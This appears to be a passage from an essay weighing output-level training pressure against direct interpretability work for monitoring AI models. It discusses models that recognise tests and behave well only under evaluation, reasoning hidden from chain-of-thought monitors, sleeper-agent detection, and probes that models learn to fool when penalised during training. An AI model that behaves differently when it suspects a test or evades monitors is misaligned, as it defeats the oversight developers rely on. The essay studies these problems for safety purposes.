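Adding a penalty to the training objective takes almost no extra compute, whereas a model with sparse weights takes far more compute to train and run. Choosing the right penalty is harder, because the result depends on the training tasks and the best strength can't be determined from accuracy on held-out data. It is also unclear whether the effect on internals holds in larger models, because most experiments that measured it used small image networks.

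Pressure on outputs can change a model's internals. In Kornblith and colleagues' image classifiers, changing only the output loss made the last hidden layer much sparser but hardly affected the earlier layers. There is no clear evidence that rewarding short responses makes a model's internals simpler.

The evidence on legibility is mixed. In Lachapelle and colleagues' experiments, training with sparse readouts separated the factors behind simple images. But when Korznikov and colleagues trained a new layer only to match a legible layer's outputs, the new layer's neurons combined many of the legible layer's neurons.

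Some researchers now doubt that ordinary models are so hard to read. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

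The essay also describes an older image classifier, InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. This fits the argument that something other than the required outputs has to favor a legible arrangement, which in this case was apparently the architecture.

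These estimates are informal, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations. Elhage and colleagues lost confidence in their own test of legibility for a similar reason. The estimates also look very different from the results of Korznikov and colleagues, whose descriptions of dense neurons were only slightly better than guessing, but those neurons came from a tiny model and the tests weren't the same. If Cammarata is right, the case for replacing direct work on internals with output pressure would be weaker, because output pressure has less to fix than its supporters assume and reading a finished model takes less work than they fear.

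### Does partial structure help?

A supporter could reply that output pressure is useful even if it makes only some of the internals legible, because partial structure might make later analysis easier. In Lachapelle and colleagues' artificial data, probes on separated features needed a third as many labels, which would save a lot of labeling for a developer who wanted hundreds of probes. Sparse readouts also helped Wong and colleagues find a flaw in a toxic-comment classifier.

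This is a good reason to try output pressure alongside direct work, but not to replace that work, since someone still has to train the probes or inspect the readout. Output pressure also reduces that work only if the monitored property is among the separated features. Partial structure can even make analysis harder if it looks complete. With softmax linear units, for example, the clean neurons apparently drew attention away from hidden features.

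### Properties that no output requires

The most serious problem is that a monitor may need information that the training outputs don't depend on. Suppose a small network has two neurons in its last layer and has to report only whether a user is asking for code. It also keeps track of whether the prompt is long and whether it is in a test. It can give the request for code its own neuron and store the sum of the other two facts in the second neuron:

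first neuron = code request  
second neuron = long prompt + test

The readout has a weight of 1 on the first neuron and 0 on the second, so it is as sparse as possible. But the second neuron is 1 both for a long prompt outside a test and for a short prompt inside one, so no probe on this layer can distinguish them. If the second neuron stored only whether the prompt is inside a test, that information would be monitorable, but the outputs wouldn't improve and the readout wouldn't be any sparser. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the network to represent that information separately.

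A property that never affects a model's outputs can't do any harm, but some properties may affect them only in situations that training didn't include. If every training example looks like a test, a model that behaves well only in tests can produce the same outputs throughout training as a model that always behaves well. Both models then have the same loss and receive the same penalty on the values or length of their outputs. Developers need a monitor for this case, and pressure on outputs can't help them with it.

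A better objection is that language models have to predict all kinds of text, including exams, experiments and stories about people who suspect a trick. Few properties are completely irrelevant to that task, so a large model will probably represent tests in some form, perhaps one that a probe can read. The detector for sleeper agents worked on models that nobody had trained for sparse outputs. But this objection suggests that ordinary training, rather than sparsity, already puts much of the information into the activations, and that a developer can get it only by examining them.

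A developer could instead train the model to report whether it is in a test. This would push the model to represent tests, but not necessarily to use the same representation when deciding how to behave. The model could learn one feature for answering the question and another that influences its actions, so a correct report would not show whether the feature behind it also influences what the model does.

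### Why developers need to know these properties

Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe, so it matters whether the model can recognize them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognize tests may appear harmless in an evaluation and behave differently after release. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the model could recognize those too.

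Developers also use a second AI system to monitor the first as it works, by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, examines new models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that these examinations indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

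One of these properties is how much a model has to write down to solve a hard problem. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit was about 6 minutes for models that AISI had tested earlier. A model that can solve such long problems this way could do a lot of reasoning that a monitor reading its text would miss.

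Researchers have already found a commercial model representing a property of this kind without writing about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method sometimes described the situation as an evaluation when the model's own text didn't mention one. The researchers corroborated this with other methods. They needed to because the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and a description could be wrong in places and still help to rebuild the activation.

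### Three ways to work on internals directly

Developers can work directly on a model's internals by reading them after training, constraining them during training, or deciding in advance where in the model particular concepts should go.

Reading a finished model's internals doesn't require retraining it and can reveal properties that nobody planned for. It can also work very well. The sleeper-agent detector, for example, had an AUROC above 99 percent. Individual neurons can also serve as detectors without labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The weakness of reading a finished model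 is that failing to find a property proves little, because the model may not represent it or the researcher may have used the wrong method.

Constraining the internals affects every part of the model, including parts no one has thought to look for. The circuits in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in comparable dense models. But the constraint applies to all concepts alike, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular one, such as the model's recognition that it is being tested, will be represented legibly.

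*Sparse Concept Anchoring* takes the opposite approach and constrains only the concepts that a developer cares about. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on autoencoders that compress a color into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They wanted the concept "red" to lie along the first of those numbers. Training minimized

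total loss = reconstruction error + crowding penalty + anchor penalty

The network scales every representation to a length of 1. The crowding penalty raises the cosine between each pair of representations to the 100th power, so it affects only near-duplicates. A cosine of 0.99 contributes about 0.37, while 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The anchor penalty is 1 minus the cosine between a representation and the chosen direction, and it applies only to examples labeled red. An average of 83 labels was enough in a training set of 96,064 samples.

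Because Fraser and Wielopolski knew where the network stored red, they could try to delete it by setting the weights into and out of the first number to zero. At first this also destroyed cyan, because training had not kept the network from using the same number for other colors. They then added penalties that pushed all colors away from the red direction early in training, before the anchor penalty pulled red back in. After this training, deleting the first number raised the error for red by 0.34, about what a random color would give, and raised the error for lime, cyan, purple, black, gray and white by 0.00.

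This is a clean result, but the reported network was the most selective of the best candidates from 60 training runs. The task is also very easy. All the autoencoder's information about a color has to pass through five numbers, which leaves almost no room for a second copy of red. A language model has many layers and text positions, and could represent the same concept in several of them.

Gradient routing works on language models and uses a different mechanism. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient Routing* that developers train networks mainly on inputs and outputs, without regard for internal mechanisms. Their method does not change the loss but controls which parts of the network learn from which examples. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the developer gives an example the mask (1, 0). The network still uses both neurons to make its prediction, but the prediction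 error passes back only through the first one. Over many such examples, the network learns to handle them with the first neuron.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the error pass back through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, "California" was the token whose readout weights aligned best with that dimension. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, even though the researchers had not restricted the error for those tokens. They could then make the model write about California by adding a single number to its activations.

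Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related concepts "absorption". It matters because a developer can never label every example of something like deception. In another experiment, they sent parts of stories about forests to a set of extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When they had labeled only some of the forest stories, deleting the neurons reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labeled ones out of training did. But a region reserved for one concept may also absorb others that the developer wants to keep separate.

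| Approach | Main cost | What it can reach | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a finished model | Labels, or training a tool to describe activations | Whatever the activations still contain | Commercial language models |
| Constraining internals | Much more compute, for sparse weights | The whole model, but no particular concept | Small language models |
| Placing chosen concepts | Some labels for each concept, and control over training | Concepts that the developer named in advance | Color autoencoders, and language models with up to 0.7 billion parameters |

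Placing chosen concepts in a model's internals is the most direct way to get properties that outputs don't require, because the developer trains for those properties directly. Like a probe, this approach needs only a small number of labels, but it also lets the developer delete a concept as well as detect it. It can't find a danger that nobody thought of. Of the three approaches, only reading a finished model is supported by evidence from systems that people use, so it is the strongest choice for a developer who needs a monitor now.

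### What laboratories are doing

Interpreting trained models has also been harder than many researchers hoped. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly wanted to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult. The team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

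These changes suggest that full explanations require too many resources, but they do not show that output pressure can replace direct work on internals, since both teams moved to other kinds of direct work. Lindsey argues that monitors that inspect activations become more urgent as models write down less of their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

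Anthropic has had more success with translating activations into text. Lindsey reports that the company now runs monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Direct work on internals can therefore already contribute to monitoring without a complete explanation of the model, but training methods that make activations easier to translate could still help. No one appears to have tested whether training for sparse outputs would do this.

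### Checking whether the pressure worked

Pressure on outputs could complement direct work on internals by making probes easier to build or activations easier to describe. To replace that work, it would have to justify developers' confidence in a model's internals without anyone examining them. That is very difficult, because a model with separated features and a model with mixed features can produce identical outputs, so no test of the outputs can determine which kind a developer has trained.

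Experience with softmax linear units suggests that it is risky to validate the training method once, on a small model, and then trust it without repeating the checks. The units helped much less in the largest model than in the smaller ones, so a developer who had checked only the smaller models would have overestimated the benefit in the largest one.

Research on "unlearning" shows that outputs can be misleading in a related case. Unlearning methods aim to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and developers often judge them by whether the model stops answering questions correctly. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone several methods meant to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The drop in test scores looked like success, and only an examination of the neurons showed how the hiding worked.

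Checks on internals can mislead too. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. To find out whether output pressure made a model more legible, a developer should run the same check on an untrained network and on a matched model trained without the pressure. If all three score about the same, the check provides no evidence that the pressure helped.

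The developer also has to avoid using the same check for training and testing. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, discusses this problem in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, for training methods that use information about internals. The simplest versions of penalizing a model whenever a probe detects something unwanted teach the model to fool the probe. Goodfire reports that running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoided this in its experiments, and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Output pressure can lead to a milder version of the problem. A developer who tries many penalty strengths and keeps the one with the best probe score has selected the model for that probe, and needs a different test to find out whether its internals became easier to monitor.
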